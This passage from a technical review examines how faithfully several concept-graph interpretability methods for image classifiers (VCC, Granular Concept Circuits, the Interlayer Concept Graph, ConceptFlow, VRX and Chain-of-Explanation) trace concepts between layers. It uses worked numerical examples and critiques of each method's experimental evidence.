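The printed formula has the opposite sign from its description. The distance ‖*F*(*a*) − *q*‖ measures how far the segment is from the later concept, so a positive derivative means that a step towards the earlier concept moves the segment away from the later one. Kowal and colleagues describe a positive value as moving it closer. Suppose the later layer had a single dimension, with *q* = 5 and *F*(*a*) = 3. If the step raises *F*(*a*), the distance shrinks and *S* is negative, so the formula leaves out a segment that the method is meant to count. A minus sign in front of the gradient would fix this. The pseudocode in the appendix uses the same gradient of the distance,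 but counts values above 1 instead of values above 0.

Even with the sign corrected, readers can mistake a negative influence for a weak positive one. VCC repeats the calculation with 20 sets of random images and keeps only edges that differ significantly from 0.5. An edge of 0.1 that passes this test means that steps towards the earlier concept moved 90% of the segments away from the later one. The printed graphs use darker lines for larger weights, so this consistent negative influence would appear as a faint line. Values below 0.5 may be common, since edges from the first layer of ResNet-50 average 0.41.

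The share of positive derivatives also does not depend on their size. Suppose "asphalt" moves every segment slightly closer to "wheel", while "round rim" moves 70% of them much closer and has almost no effect on the rest. "Asphalt" then gets an edge of up to 1, and "round rim" an edge of 0.7 or a little more. The earlier concept also does not have to be present, because a network can be sensitive to a step towards asphalt in a picture that contains none. An edge is therefore better described as a tendency across examples than as the amount that one concept added to another.

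### How well do VCC's tests support its edges?

Kowal and colleagues tested the nodes by suppressing them. They used 50 random classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found concepts at four layers of each network. At each layer they picked one concept at random and subtracted its direction from the activations:

*z*′ = *z* − ε *q* / ‖*q*‖

As ε increased, subtracting the concepts lowered accuracy on the class faster than subtracting random directions did, both in convolutional networks and in a vision transformer. The concepts clearly matter more than random directions, but random directions are a weak comparison. A concept's centre is an average of real activations from the class, so subtracting it is likely to weaken much of the signal in the layer, while a random direction may have little to do with that signal. Concepts taken from an unrelated class would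 have been a harder comparison. Either comparison tests only the nodes, so the result would be the same even if every edge were wrong.

For the edges, Kowal and colleagues calculated each concept's average path strength by averaging the edges along each path from the concept to the class logit, then averaging over all the paths. They also ran the concept's segments through the network and summed the class logits. The two quantities correlated positively in all six networks they tested. They present the results as scatter plots without a correlation coefficient.

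Wrong edges can produce the same path strength as correct ones. Suppose a concept has edges of 0.9 to "wheel" and 0.1 to "sky", and these have edges of 0.8 and 0.4 to the class logit. The edges along the two paths average 0.85 and 0.25, so the path strength is 0.55. Swapping the first two edges would wrongly show the concept building "sky" and hardly affecting "wheel". The paths would then average 0.45 and 0.65, but the path strength would still be 0.55.

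Other features of the test could produce a correlation even if the edges between concepts were wrong. The last edge in each path is an ordinary TCAV score for the class, which should be related to the logit regardless of the other edges. The logits are summed rather than averaged, so the size of a cluster affects the total. Segments in later layers cover more of the object, and the edges there tend to be stronger, so comparing concepts from different layers could also make the two quantities rise together. The correlation is reasonable evidence that strong paths start from concepts relevant to the class, but not that one particular concept contributes to another.

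### What the graphs show

Kowal and colleagues used the graphs to compare networks. In ResNet-50, the average number of concepts per class fell from 10.4 at the first of four layers to 3.0 at the last, and the branching factor, which describes how widely the connections spread, fell from 5.5 to 2.9. When they analysed all the layers of three networks for ten classes, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, roughly a third of the way through the network. The branching factor ranged from 5 to 15 and then dropped to about two near the output. The last layer typically had two concepts, one for the object and one for its background. For "tow truck", both the trucks and their surroundings were strongly linked to the class.

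These counts depend on the method as well as the network. No layer can have more than 25 concepts, and lower layers have more segments to cluster because each step down subdivides the segments from the layer above. "Two concepts in the last layer" therefore means two clusters that VCC's procedure kept. Comparisons between networks are more informative because the same procedure applies to each. Transformers, for instance, had more varied edges into the class logit than convolutional networks, although differences in graph shape may also reflect how well the clustering suits each architecture.

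Kowal and colleagues also used VCC to examine a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet-50 had classified as a rickshaw. They built a graph for each class, divided the photograph into segments, and matched each segment to the nearest concept in either graph. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts. The background and the collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts, starting at the second layer. They say only that these rickshaw concepts "may cause the error", which is plausible because rickshaws often have hoods. However, they did not remove the hood or suppress its concept to see whether the prediction changed. The analysis depends mostly on which concept centre is closest to each segment, so errors in the graphs' edges would have little effect on it.

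### Weaknesses of concept activation vectors

Each VCC edge depends on a concept activation vector. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies three ways these vectors can mislead.

The vectors can be inconsistent across layers. Let *F* map the activations of one layer to those of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ consistent if

*F*(*a* + *v*₁) = *F*(*a*) + *v*₂

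for every input. In other words, adding the first vector in the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the second in the later layer. They prove that for a smooth *F* this is possible only if *F* is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly every *v*₁. A real network is unlikely to have that form. In ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" in neighbouring layers were closer to consistent than random vectors, but even a second vector optimised for the purpose left some error.

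The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. For one class, the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, even though linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. To measure how common this was, they scored each pairing of concept and class from 0 (the layers split evenly between positive and negative) to 1 (all layers agree). The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for selected ImageNet concepts and classes. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% of those on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower.

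VCC trains new vectors at each layer, so it doesn't assume that they are consistent across layers. However, a reader who sees the name "wheel" at three layers might take the three nodes to be the same concept. The choice of layers also affects which influences the graph shows, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no method for choosing the layers.

Vectors can also be entangled, meaning that a vector for one concept partly represents another. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. In a network trained on it, "red" scored high for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network had classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not rely on colour. Instead, the vector for "red" overlapped with the vector for "triangle", so the score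 for "red" reflected the influence of "triangle". Concepts that exclude each other can be entangled too. The vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also represented "not blue" and "not green".

The same could happen with wheels and asphalt in a VCC. Blanking out the surroundings keeps asphalt out of the wheel segments, but the two appeared together throughout training, so the network may represent them in overlapping directions. An edge from "asphalt" could then partly measure the influence of "wheel".

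The third weakness is that the vector depends on where the concept appears in the example images. When the stripes were all on the left, the vector had almost no length at positions on the right, so it represented "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to test the network. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, vectors for stripes on the left scored highly, while the scores of vectors for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors.

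They recommend computing vectors at several layers, checking the similarity between vectors for related concepts, and mapping each vector's length across the image. They applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma. With random images as counterexamples, the linear classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50% to 65% accuracy, barely above chance. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% when the counterexamples were images in which doctors had marked the concept as absent. But concepts with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, then often had the most similar vectors, probably because they shared counterexamples.

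Many of the resulting TCAV scores agreed across layers, and atypical features counted towards malignancy, as a doctor would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts. Vectors can therefore produce plausible, stable results even when they don't represent the concepts they are labelled with. VCC avoids the problem of shared "absent" images by using random counterexamples, but its edges would still benefit from the other checks.

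### Granular Concept Circuits

One way to avoid these vectors is to link the network's own neurons. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, do this for a single image, treating a whole channel as one neuron if the network is convolutional. They start from neurons whose activation for the image is in the top 1% compared with other images. They link each of these root neurons to neurons in the next layer, then link those to neurons in the layer after, and continue until no neuron meets their two criteria.

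The first criterion is an intervention. They set the source neuron to zero and record how far each neuron in the next layer falls. With *h* and *h*′ as the next neuron's activation before and after, its sensitivity is

max(0, *h* − *h*′)

divided by the sum of these values over the whole layer. A statistical rule for extreme values sets the threshold, so only unusually sensitive neurons qualify.

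The second criterion is whether the neurons respond to the same pictures. Kwon and colleagues collect the images that activate each neuron most strongly and calculate the proportion of the source's images that are also among the target's. This overlap must exceed the average for the target layer. Each root neuron then produces its own circuit. For a picture of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including some they associated with the sky, flags and a clock.

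The researchers evaluated the circuits by switching off the neurons in them and measuring the average logit over 100 ImageNet images. They compared this with switching off the same number of neurons at random, or the same number from outside the circuits.

| | Original logit | Circuits off | Random neurons off | Outside neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
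| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Switching off the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits. The paper gives 1.74 for the last figure, which does not match its values for the four networks. Across three transformer-based models, average accuracy fell from 73.6% to 39.7% with the circuits off, but only to 72.8% with random neurons off.

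Kwon and colleagues' experiment supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the circuits are faithful and complete. They define a faithful circuit as one that can perform the task by itself. Testing that would require switching off everything outside the circuit, but they switched off only an equal number of outside neurons. The comparison is also uneven because the method starts with the most active neurons for the image, and removing them should do more damage than removing typical neurons. Comparing the circuit with equally active neurons chosen without using links would show whether the links add anything. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since loosening the threshold in ResNet-50 admitted many more links without increasing the damage.

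Kwon and colleagues tested the edges, but only in the last block of ResNet-50. Performance fell when they removed the highest-ranked edges first and recovered when they added those edges first. An earlier gradient-based method, which builds one circuit for several images, produced slightly steeper curves, but they argue that their method has the advantage of separating the concepts into different circuits. They also surveyed 33 people, which measured the plausibility of the explanations. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% preferred the concepts to VCC's.

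A misclassified dog provides better evidence. ResNet-50 had labelled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues switched off and then doubled each circuit found in the last block. The logit for "schipperke" rose most when they switched off a circuit whose images looked like soccer balls, and when they doubled one related to the dog. Unlike VCC's account of the rickshaw, this explanation implied what an intervention would do, and the result agreed with it. It is still one example, and it concerned whole circuits rather than individual links.

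The two criteria can conflict. Kwon and colleagues call a link "spurious" if the target neuron depends strongly on the source but the two respond to different pictures. Yet the dependence is real, because they measured it by intervention. Deleting the link makes the graph easier to read but omits something the network does. The filter also favours chains in which a concept stays much the same, such as their peacock example, which goes from blue tones to blue scales to blue patterns. A link from "wheel" to "school bus" might fail, because the images that best activate a wheel detector could show bicycles and lorries. This is a serious drawback for a trace meant to show how different concepts combine.

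### The Interlayer Concept Graph

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, return to concepts spread across many neurons. Their Interlayer Concept Graph describes a single image, and its edges keep the size and sign of each contribution.

Concept Traces represents the activations at each image position as a combination of concept vectors, **x** ≈ *V***u**, where the columns of *V* are the concepts and **u** holds the concept activations. A penalty on the total size of **u** keeps most of its entries at zero. The concepts are cluster centres computed from 50,000 activation vectors per layer, and each layer has eight times as many concepts as channels.

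For an edge, they first rebuild the earlier layer's activations from its concepts and run the result through the part of the network between the two layers. They then calculate how well the output aligns with a later concept **v**:

*A* = Σ *u*ᵢ cos(**x̃**ᵢ, **v**), summed over image positions *i*

Here **x̃**ᵢ is the output at position *i*, and *u*ᵢ is the activation of the later concept there. To divide *A* among the earlier concepts, they use integrated gradients. All the earlier activations grow together from zero to their actual values, which corresponds to a scale α that runs from 0 to 1. For an earlier concept with activation *u* at one position, the contribution is

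*u* ∫₀¹ (∂*A*/∂*u*) dα

with the derivative taken at each stage of the scaling. The edge is the sum over all positions. Averaging along the way avoids some of the double counting in the previous section. For the classifier that computes 4*wy*, integrated gradients gives "wheel" and "yellow" 2 each instead of 4. These are also the Shapley values, so the edges still can't reveal that the two concepts work only together.

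Kim, Han and Kwak tested the edges directly. For 100 ImageNet images and pairs of layers in ResNet-50, they deleted the earlier concepts in order of their contribution to a later concept and recorded how fast the later concept's alignment fell. They also started with no concepts and inserted them in the same order. Integrated gradients gave the steepest fall and the fastest rise among the attribution rules they compared. During insertion, the alignment sometimes exceeded its original value until they reached the concepts with negative contributions. This is expected if the signs are right, and a graph that recorded only positive links could not have predicted it.

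This test is more relevant than the correlation in VCC because it changes the earlier concepts and then measures the later one. But it only compared rules for computing the same edges, so it doesn't show whether the graph is better than VCC or Granular Concept Circuits. It also used rebuilt activations. At the reported layers, the rebuilding error was 37% to 69% of the size of the original activations, which means that 13% to 47% of the signal was missing in terms of squared size. The edges may accurately describe what the network does with the rebuilt activations, but the real activations include a large remainder that no node represents.

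Kim, Han and Kwak chose cluster centres because sparse autoencoders did worse, with errors above 100% at six of the eight layers. Replacing the activations with zeros would give an error of 100%, so those autoencoders must have been a poor fit, and better-trained ones might change the comparison.

Kim, Han and Kwak illustrate the graph with two errors. In the first, ResNet-50 labelled a tiger cat as a boxer dog. The graph showed one route from striped feline features in the lower half of the image to "tiger cat", and a competing route from the upper half to "boxer". In the second, an attacker had made tiny changes to a picture of a border collie so that the network classified it as a sea slug. The graph suggested that a "black-white stripe" concept, normally part of the dog's fur, had combined with a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. Neither account includes an experiment that blocks the suspected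 route. The researchers say they don't claim to identify causes, and they list intervention as future work.

### One link, four different edges

The four weighted methods can disagree even about a simple network. Suppose a later concept, "wheel", has the activation

*h* = max(0, 3*r* + 0.5*a* − 1.5*s*)

where *r*, *a* and *s* are the activations of "rim", "asphalt" and "sky". All three are 1 in a particular image, so *h* is 2. The table applies each rule to *h* itself, leaving out the distances, alignment scores and thresholds of the full methods. For Granular Concept Circuits, it gives the fall in *h* before the division by the falls across the whole layer, because that sum depends on neurons outside the example. The table also assumes that the derivatives have the same signs in every example, and it reads VCC's edge as Kowal and colleagues describe it in words.

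| Rule for the edge | "Rim" | "Asphalt" | "Sky" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation (share of relevance) | 150% | 25% | −75% |
| VCC (share of positive derivatives) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Granular Concept Circuits (fall after deletion, before division) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interlayer Concept Graph (integrated gradients) | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

VCC gives "rim" and "asphalt" the same edge, although "rim" adds six times as much. Granular Concept Circuits gives "sky" no edge, yet deleting "sky" would raise *h* from 2 to 3.5. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients agree here, since 3 is 150% of 2, but neither gives the effect of deleting "rim". Deleting it lowers *h* by only 2, because the activation can't go below zero. The effect also depends on the rest of the image. Without "sky", deleting "rim" would lower *h* by 3, from 3.5 to 0.5.

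## What can traces built from co-activation, imitation or narration show?

The edges in the previous section all came from the classifier's own computation, through gradients, relevance or switching off a neuron. In other traces, an edge may record that two concepts tend to appear together, or it may come from a second model trained to copy the classifier. In some recent work, a language model supplies the edges while writing a prose account. These traces look much like the earlier graphs and are often easier to read, but they support weaker conclusions.

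### Links between concepts that appear together

Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, group a network's activations into clusters they call "visual words". At each image position, a convolutional layer produces a vector with one activation per channel. The researchers fit a Gaussian mixture model to these vectors, which treats them as coming from a fixed number of overlapping clusters, and assign each position to its most probable cluster. For VGG-16, they modelled four layers with 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 words. A vocabulary for all of ImageNet would not have fitted in their GPU's memory, so each model covers one class and the classes the network confuses with it.

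They link the layers by counting. The receptive field of a position in a later layer is the set of earlier positions that feed into it. For a later word *s* and an earlier word *t*, the score is

(number of times *t* occurs in the receptive fields of *s*) × log [*P*(*t* | *s*) / *P*(*t*)]

Here *P*(*t* | *s*) is the share of positions in the receptive fields of *s* that *t* occupies, and *P*(*t*) is its share of all positions. The algorithm starts from the predicted class, keeps the few earlier words with the highest scores, and repeats this from those words until it reaches the lowest layer. The count can come from one photograph or a whole class, so the same model explains both.

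The score approximates how much each earlier word raises the probability of the later one. It treats the positions in a receptive field as independent, which they rarely are, because neighbouring positions tend to show the same object. Ten positions of grass therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence for whatever tends to appear with grass. The score also adds a separate term for each word, so it can't represent two words that matter only in combination. The scores don't add up to a logit, so the sum claim does not apply to them.

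In the graph for "pineapple", the top layer's words include one the researchers named "grassy head", which traces back to a "vegetation" word and then to green textures and diagonal lines. VGG-16 labelled one photograph of a pineapple "swing", while ResNet-50 classified it correctly, with top words that covered the pineapple itself. The graph for VGG-16's error runs from isolated vertical lines, through vertical stripes, to a word for vertical rope shapes. This explanation is believable, since swings hang from ropes, but Konforti and colleagues did not remove the vertical lines to see whether VGG-16's prediction changed.

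Their numerical test covered the words but not the edges. For a ResNet-20 that sorts small pictures into ten classes, they counted how often each word occurred in an image and trained a linear classifier on the counts. With 50 words in the final layer, the classifier's error rate approached the network's 8.8%. This gives the representation claim limited support, because it shows that the words keep the information needed to tell the classes apart. However, the researchers had trained the vocabulary for exactly this task, after finding that doing so gave lower error rates than fitting the activations alone.

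Those edges can be strong even when one concept has no influence on the other. Imagine a network that detects sails from triangles and white cloth, and gives its "water" word no weight. Most photographs of sails come from lakes and harbours. Suppose water fills 10% of positions in general, but 40% of the positions in the receptive fields of "sail". The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. Konforti and colleagues draw an arrow when the logarithm is positive and highlight it when the value exceeds 1, so their graph could show a highlighted arrow from "water" to "sail". Yet erasing "water" from the activations would leave "sail" unchanged. The two concepts occur together because of where people photograph boats, and neither affects the other inside the network.

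The graph can also omit a suppressive link that the network depends on. A concept that suppresses another will rarely appear beside it, and a word that never occurs in a receptive field has a count of 0 and therefore a score of 0. Granular Concept Circuits also checked whether two neurons respond to the same pictures, but only to filter links that an intervention had already found.

### Concepts that rise and fall together

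A related approach compares concepts across many images. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) start from a list of concepts that people wrote in advance. They annotated two datasets. The first has handwritten digits, which a network sorts into odd and even, and 21 concepts ranging from strokes to the digits themselves. The second has ten kinds of animal, which a network sorts into carnivores and herbivores, and 49 concepts ranging from colours to species. The networks have only three and five convolutional layers, followed by an attention module. This module compares the image's features with each concept and outputs a score for the concept's relevance, called the concept attention.

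To connect a filter with concepts, Mu and colleagues generate a picture of the pattern that the filter has learned. They overlay it on an input image, run the edited image through the network, and record the concept attentions at the end. Repeating this for many images gives a list of attentions for each filter and concept. They then compare the lists from filters in neighbouring layers, using Spearman's rank correlation:

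ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of images and *d* is the difference between an image's ranks in the two lists. Suppose five photographs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for "water" in one filter's list and 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 for "sail" in the other's. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 0.9. ConceptFlow considers only the most active concepts for each filter, takes the absolute value of ρ, and draws a link if it reaches a threshold. For the digit 7, links run from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape", and from there to "digit 7".

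Both lists come from edited versions of the same images, so anything that varies between the images is a common cause of changes in both. A harbour scene will raise "water" in one list and "sail" in the other even if the weight connecting the two filters is 0. The lists also don't isolate the two layers, because every attention comes from the end of the network, after the edited image has passed through all of it.

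A correlation also has no direction, so the arrow points from "water" to "sail" only because the "water" filter is in the earlier layer. At each image position, the attentions to all the concepts sum to 1, so when one rises, others have to fall. This can make two concepts negatively correlated, and taking the absolute value can then turn that correlation into a link.

Mu and colleagues state that the transitions are faithful because the concepts at both ends are among the most active for their filters, but two concepts can meet that condition without being connected. Their experiments on individual images are better evidence for the nodes. Brightening the corner of a 7 raised the attention to "cornered shape" and "digit 7", and masking a seal lowered the attention to concepts related to seals. So, at least in these examples, the attentions respond to the right parts of the picture, which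 gives some support to the representation claim.

The researchers also intervened inside the network by setting the weight between linked filters to 0. They lowered the threshold for a link step by step to cut more connections. On the digits, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, as the share of connections removed approached 30%. Cutting nearly 95% of the connections between unlinked filters still left accuracy at about 60%. In this network, connections between filters with correlated attentions mattered more than the others.

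But setting a weight to 0 stops everything that passes between two filters. If someone shuffled the names on the links, so that "vertical stroke" led to "digit 4" instead of "cornered shape", the experiment would cut the same weights and give the same result. The experiment therefore supports the intervention claim for pairs of filters, but not for the concepts the trace names.

The result for the animals is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell as low as 40% after the researchers cut the linked connections, and to about 60% with the other pruning methods. The two classes split 60 to 40, so a network that gave the same answer to every image would score either 60% or 40%, depending on the answer. Mu and colleagues regard 40% as worse than guessing, and so as a sign that they had disrupted an essential semantic structure. But the pruned networks might have differed only in which answer they gave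 to every image.

### Explaining an imitation

Explanations based on a surrogate model are less direct than co-occurrence methods, which at least describe the classifier's own activations. In *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) train a second network to imitate the classifier, then explain that second network. They call their system the visual reasoning explanation framework (VRX).

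VRX first finds a few important concepts for each class by running ACE, the clustering method described earlier, only on the regions that a Grad-CAM heatmap marks as important. It then cuts the image into patches, matches them to the concepts, and builds a separate graph for each candidate class. Each node holds the features that the original classifier computed for a concept's patch, or a placeholder if the concept is missing. An edge joins each pair of concepts and holds the positions of their patches and a trainable, class-specific weight *e*ⱼᵢ for how strongly concept *i* depends on concept *j*.

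A graph network then updates each node using its neighbours. Leaving out the positions, one layer computes

*f*ᵢ′ = *W*₁*f*ᵢ + Σ *e*ⱼᵢ*W*₂*f*ⱼ, summed over the neighbouring concepts *j*

where *f*ᵢ holds the features of concept *i*. After three such layers, a small network combines the graphs for all the classes into one score per class. Training uses distillation, which means adjusting the surrogate until its outputs match the classifier's. The quantity to minimize is

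‖σ(*G*(*h*)) − σ(*F*(*I*))‖₁

where *F*(*I*) is the classifier's output for image *I*, *G*(*h*) is the surrogate's output for the graphs *h* built from that image, and σ normalizes both. During training, Ge and colleagues randomly mask one of the detected concepts in the image, so the surrogate also learns how the classifier responds when a part is missing.

The contribution scores in the finished explanation are gradients of the surrogate's class score, multiplied by its internal features. They describe the surrogate and apply to the classifier only if the two work in the same way. For one photograph of a school bus, the surrogate's outputs were nearly identical to those of GoogLeNet, the classifier it imitated. The paper also has a chart comparing decisions when various concepts are masked, but gives no overall rate of agreement.

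Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019) did measure how often an earlier and simpler surrogate agreed with its network. In *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, they trained linear classifiers to detect labelled concepts in ResNet-50's activations, recorded each concept as present or absent, and fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions. With four classes (flower, dog, car and person), a tree with at most five levels matched the network's prediction 91.34% of the time. The tree shows explicitly how concepts combine. For example, "eyebrow" without "wheel" leads to "person".

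*CHAIN* (Wang, Cui and Wang, 2020) switches off sets of channels in an earlier layer, records how a later concept changes, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. It then rewrites the model's weights as a combination of concepts in the earlier layer. One of its chains leads from "pasture" to "horse", "torso", "skin" and finally "orange". Because these links rest on interventions, they bear on the intervention claim, at least for small changes. However, a linear model can't represent an interaction, and the order from scenes to colours is partly a design choice, since the method assigns scenes, objects, parts, materials and colours to successive layers in advance.

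### Why matching outputs does not mean matching reasoning

Ge and colleagues want the surrogate to follow the classifier's reasoning, and they reduce this to producing the same output. But a surrogate can easily match the output without following the reasoning. Suppose a classifier recognizes fire engines by their red paint, while the surrogate works from four concepts: grill, bumper, wheel and ladder. In 98 of 100 test photographs, the vehicle either is red and has a ladder or is not red and has no ladder. A surrogate that relies entirely on the ladder will agree with the classifier on those 98, and its explanation will show a large contribution from "ladder", which the classifier ignores. Only the other two photographs, such as one of a red fire engine without a ladder, could expose the difference.

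A surrogate can use only the information it receives, so when a concept is missing, its influence is attributed to something that accompanies it. In VRX, each node starts with 2,048 numbers from the classifier, so the node named "ladder" may also encode that the ladder's surroundings are red. A single patch might even contain enough information to identify the class, and the surrogate could then match the classifier while making little use of the edges. Training the same surrogate without edges would show how much they contribute.

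High agreement also means less when the classifier is usually right. Two models that each classify 95% of the images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, however they work. The decision tree's 91.34% agreement on four easily distinguished classes is therefore weak evidence about ResNet-50's reasoning. Agreement on the images that the network got wrong would be more informative, because a model that had only learned the correct classes would not reproduce the mistakes.

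Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and the classifier would not settle the mechanism claim, as with the two procedures in the first section. If the surrogate responds as the classifier does whenever someone removes or alters a concept, the intervention claim is well supported. Training on images with one masked concept helps with this, but it doesn't cover images missing several concepts.

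### Correcting errors with a surrogate

The better evidence for VRX comes from experiments on the original classifiers. In one, the network Xception had labelled a fire engine as an ambulance, and VRX gave the wheel a negative contribution to "fire engine". When the researchers replaced that patch with a higher-scoring wheel from another fire engine, Xception classified the image correctly. A random patch did not correct the label, and neither did replacing a patch that already scored well.

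They repeated the experiment on 119 images that Xception had misclassified:

| Edit | Images still misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 119 |
| Replace low-scoring concepts with random patches | 117 |
| Replace high-scoring concepts with equally good ones | 115 |
| Replace or modify what VRX identifies as the problem | 5 |

This bears on the intervention claim, since VRX implied what an edit would do to Xception, and the edit had that effect in 114 of 119 cases. But the guided edit may have worked because it adds strong evidence for the correct class, whereas a random patch adds none and exchanging one good patch for another adds little. Pasting an equally good patch over a region chosen by a heatmap or at random would have tested whether VRX had picked the right place. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the concepts (nodes) from that of their arrangement (edges), because VRX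 attributed 108 of the 119 errors to both.

Another experiment focused on arrangement. Ge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell toy buses, military vehicles and tanks apart, but showed it each type in only one pose. On test images with all three poses, its average accuracy was 50%. For most of the misclassified images, VRX gave the concepts positive scores and the relationships between them mostly negative ones, which suggested a problem with the pose. The researchers then added 450 training images of military vehicles. Accuracy rose to 60% when these images covered all three poses, but stayed at 50% when they all had the original pose.

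VRX identified a bias that the researchers had planted, so they could check the diagnosis against a known answer. This is a useful test, but it is a single case. The retraining is weaker evidence than it seems, because more varied poses would have helped even if VRX had found nothing. Moving a fire engine's wheels into the sky also lowered the scores of the edges to the wheels. This confirms that the surrogate is sensitive to position, but Xception may not be equally sensitive.

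### Accounts written by a language model

Someone still has to interpret a graph of patches. *CoE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for this, in a method called Chain-of-Explanation that explains image classifiers such as ResNet-152. For each of 3,840 channels in four layers, the method uses concept relevance propagation to collect 15 representative image patches. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, describes each patch in three words, and a smaller language model merges words with the same meaning. Even after merging, the average channel had 12.7 different words in the last of the four layers and 18.3 in the third.

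The method turns these words into a score for how many meanings a channel has. If *p*ᵢ is word *i*'s share of all the words for the channel, and *m* is the number of different words, the score is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *m*

This is the entropy of the words, scaled so that the maximum is 1. Without padding, a channel with just three equally common words would score 1, the same as a thoroughly mixed one, so the method adds dummy words, each with a count of 1, to bring short lists up to 15 words.

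The padding makes the scores hard to interpret on their own. Suppose all 15 patches show sharks, and GPT-4o describes every one as "shark", "water" and "blue". Most people would call that a single concept, but with each word occurring 15 times and 12 dummy words added as padding, it scores about 0.70. A real channel that responds mainly to sharks and water scored 0.81, not far above this. The scores make more sense as comparisons between channels. For 300 pairs of channels, the score matched human judgments about which had more meanings 75% of the time.

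To explain a prediction, Chain-of-Explanation selects the most relevant channels in each layer, about three on average. For each channel, a language model chooses the word that best fits an automatically generated caption of the image. It then writes a paragraph based on the chosen words, the relevance values, the caption, the prediction and the correct label. In one example, ResNet-152 had labelled a tench, a freshwater fish, as a mosquito net. The paragraph follows channels named "fish" and "mesh" through the middle layers to "net" and "hexagon" in the last, and concludes that the net misled the classifier.

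The relevance values in Chain-of-Explanation measure how important each channel is to the prediction, not how much one channel affects the next, so the language model supplies the steps between channels. The sum claim also fails, because the method keeps only a few channels and rescales each layer to a maximum of 1.

GPT-4o rated explanations of 500 images, and people rated explanations of 100 of those images, with three people judging each explanation. GPT-4o and the human raters scored each explanation out of 2 for accuracy, for completeness and for how easily users could understand it. The table shows the average totals out of 6.

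| Method | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Channel descriptions written by people | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| Chain-of-Explanation without the caption-based choice of words | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Full Chain-of-Explanation | 5.06 | 5.04 |

The agreement between the two sets of ratings eases the worry that GPT-4o might favour text built from its own descriptions. But Yu and colleagues deliberately left fidelity out of the criteria because, they argue, the existing circuit method already provides it. Under "accuracy", raters judged whether the text was relevant and free of unnecessary material, and they could not check it against the classifier's computation. The scores therefore measure plausibility and provide no evidence about any of the four claims.

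Most of the improvement came from choosing words to fit the caption, which added 1.81 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 1.70 in people's. This step would make the text more convincing even if the chosen words were wrong. Channel 103 in the second layer is "grass" for a dog in a field, "fish" for the tench, "face" for a terrier, "edges" for a stone wall and "stars" for a space shuttle. The caption describes the picture, and the classifier never sees the caption, so it can't show what the channel responded to, though the channel may well respond to all of these. The explanation of another misclassified fish connects a channel named "orange" to "the orange lines mentioned in the image caption".

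Such an account can be wrong about the circuit or about what its channels represent, and the two errors need different tests. The circuit is wrong if the selected channels had little effect on the prediction, and then even a perfect description of them would mislead. Researchers could check this for the tench by switching off the "net" channel and seeing whether the logit for "mosquito net" falls.

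The narration is wrong if the channels did matter but the text misnames them or describes steps between them that nobody measured. Switching channels off would not reveal this. A better test would give the language model the caption and label of one image and the channels from another. If the paragraph is as convincing as before, it depends more on the caption than on the classifier. Withholding the correct label would also help, because the label reveals when the prediction is a mistake, and the language model can then select channels that seem to explain it. Errors in the circuit are currently hard to notice in the text, since a channel that had no effect on the prediction still gets a name that suits the picture.

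## How do sparse replacement models trace concepts through a transformer?

Chain-of-Explanation did not measure the steps between its channels. Sparse replacement models make those steps easier to calculate. Researchers replace the parts of a network that are hardest to follow with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate those parts. They then calculate the links between concepts from the transcoders' weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed a version for language models, which several groups have since adapted to images.

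The method applies to transformers, which split their input into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in a language model, and a square patch of the image in an image classifier. Each token has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. In every layer, attention copies information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the stream.

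### Why the MLP hides the links

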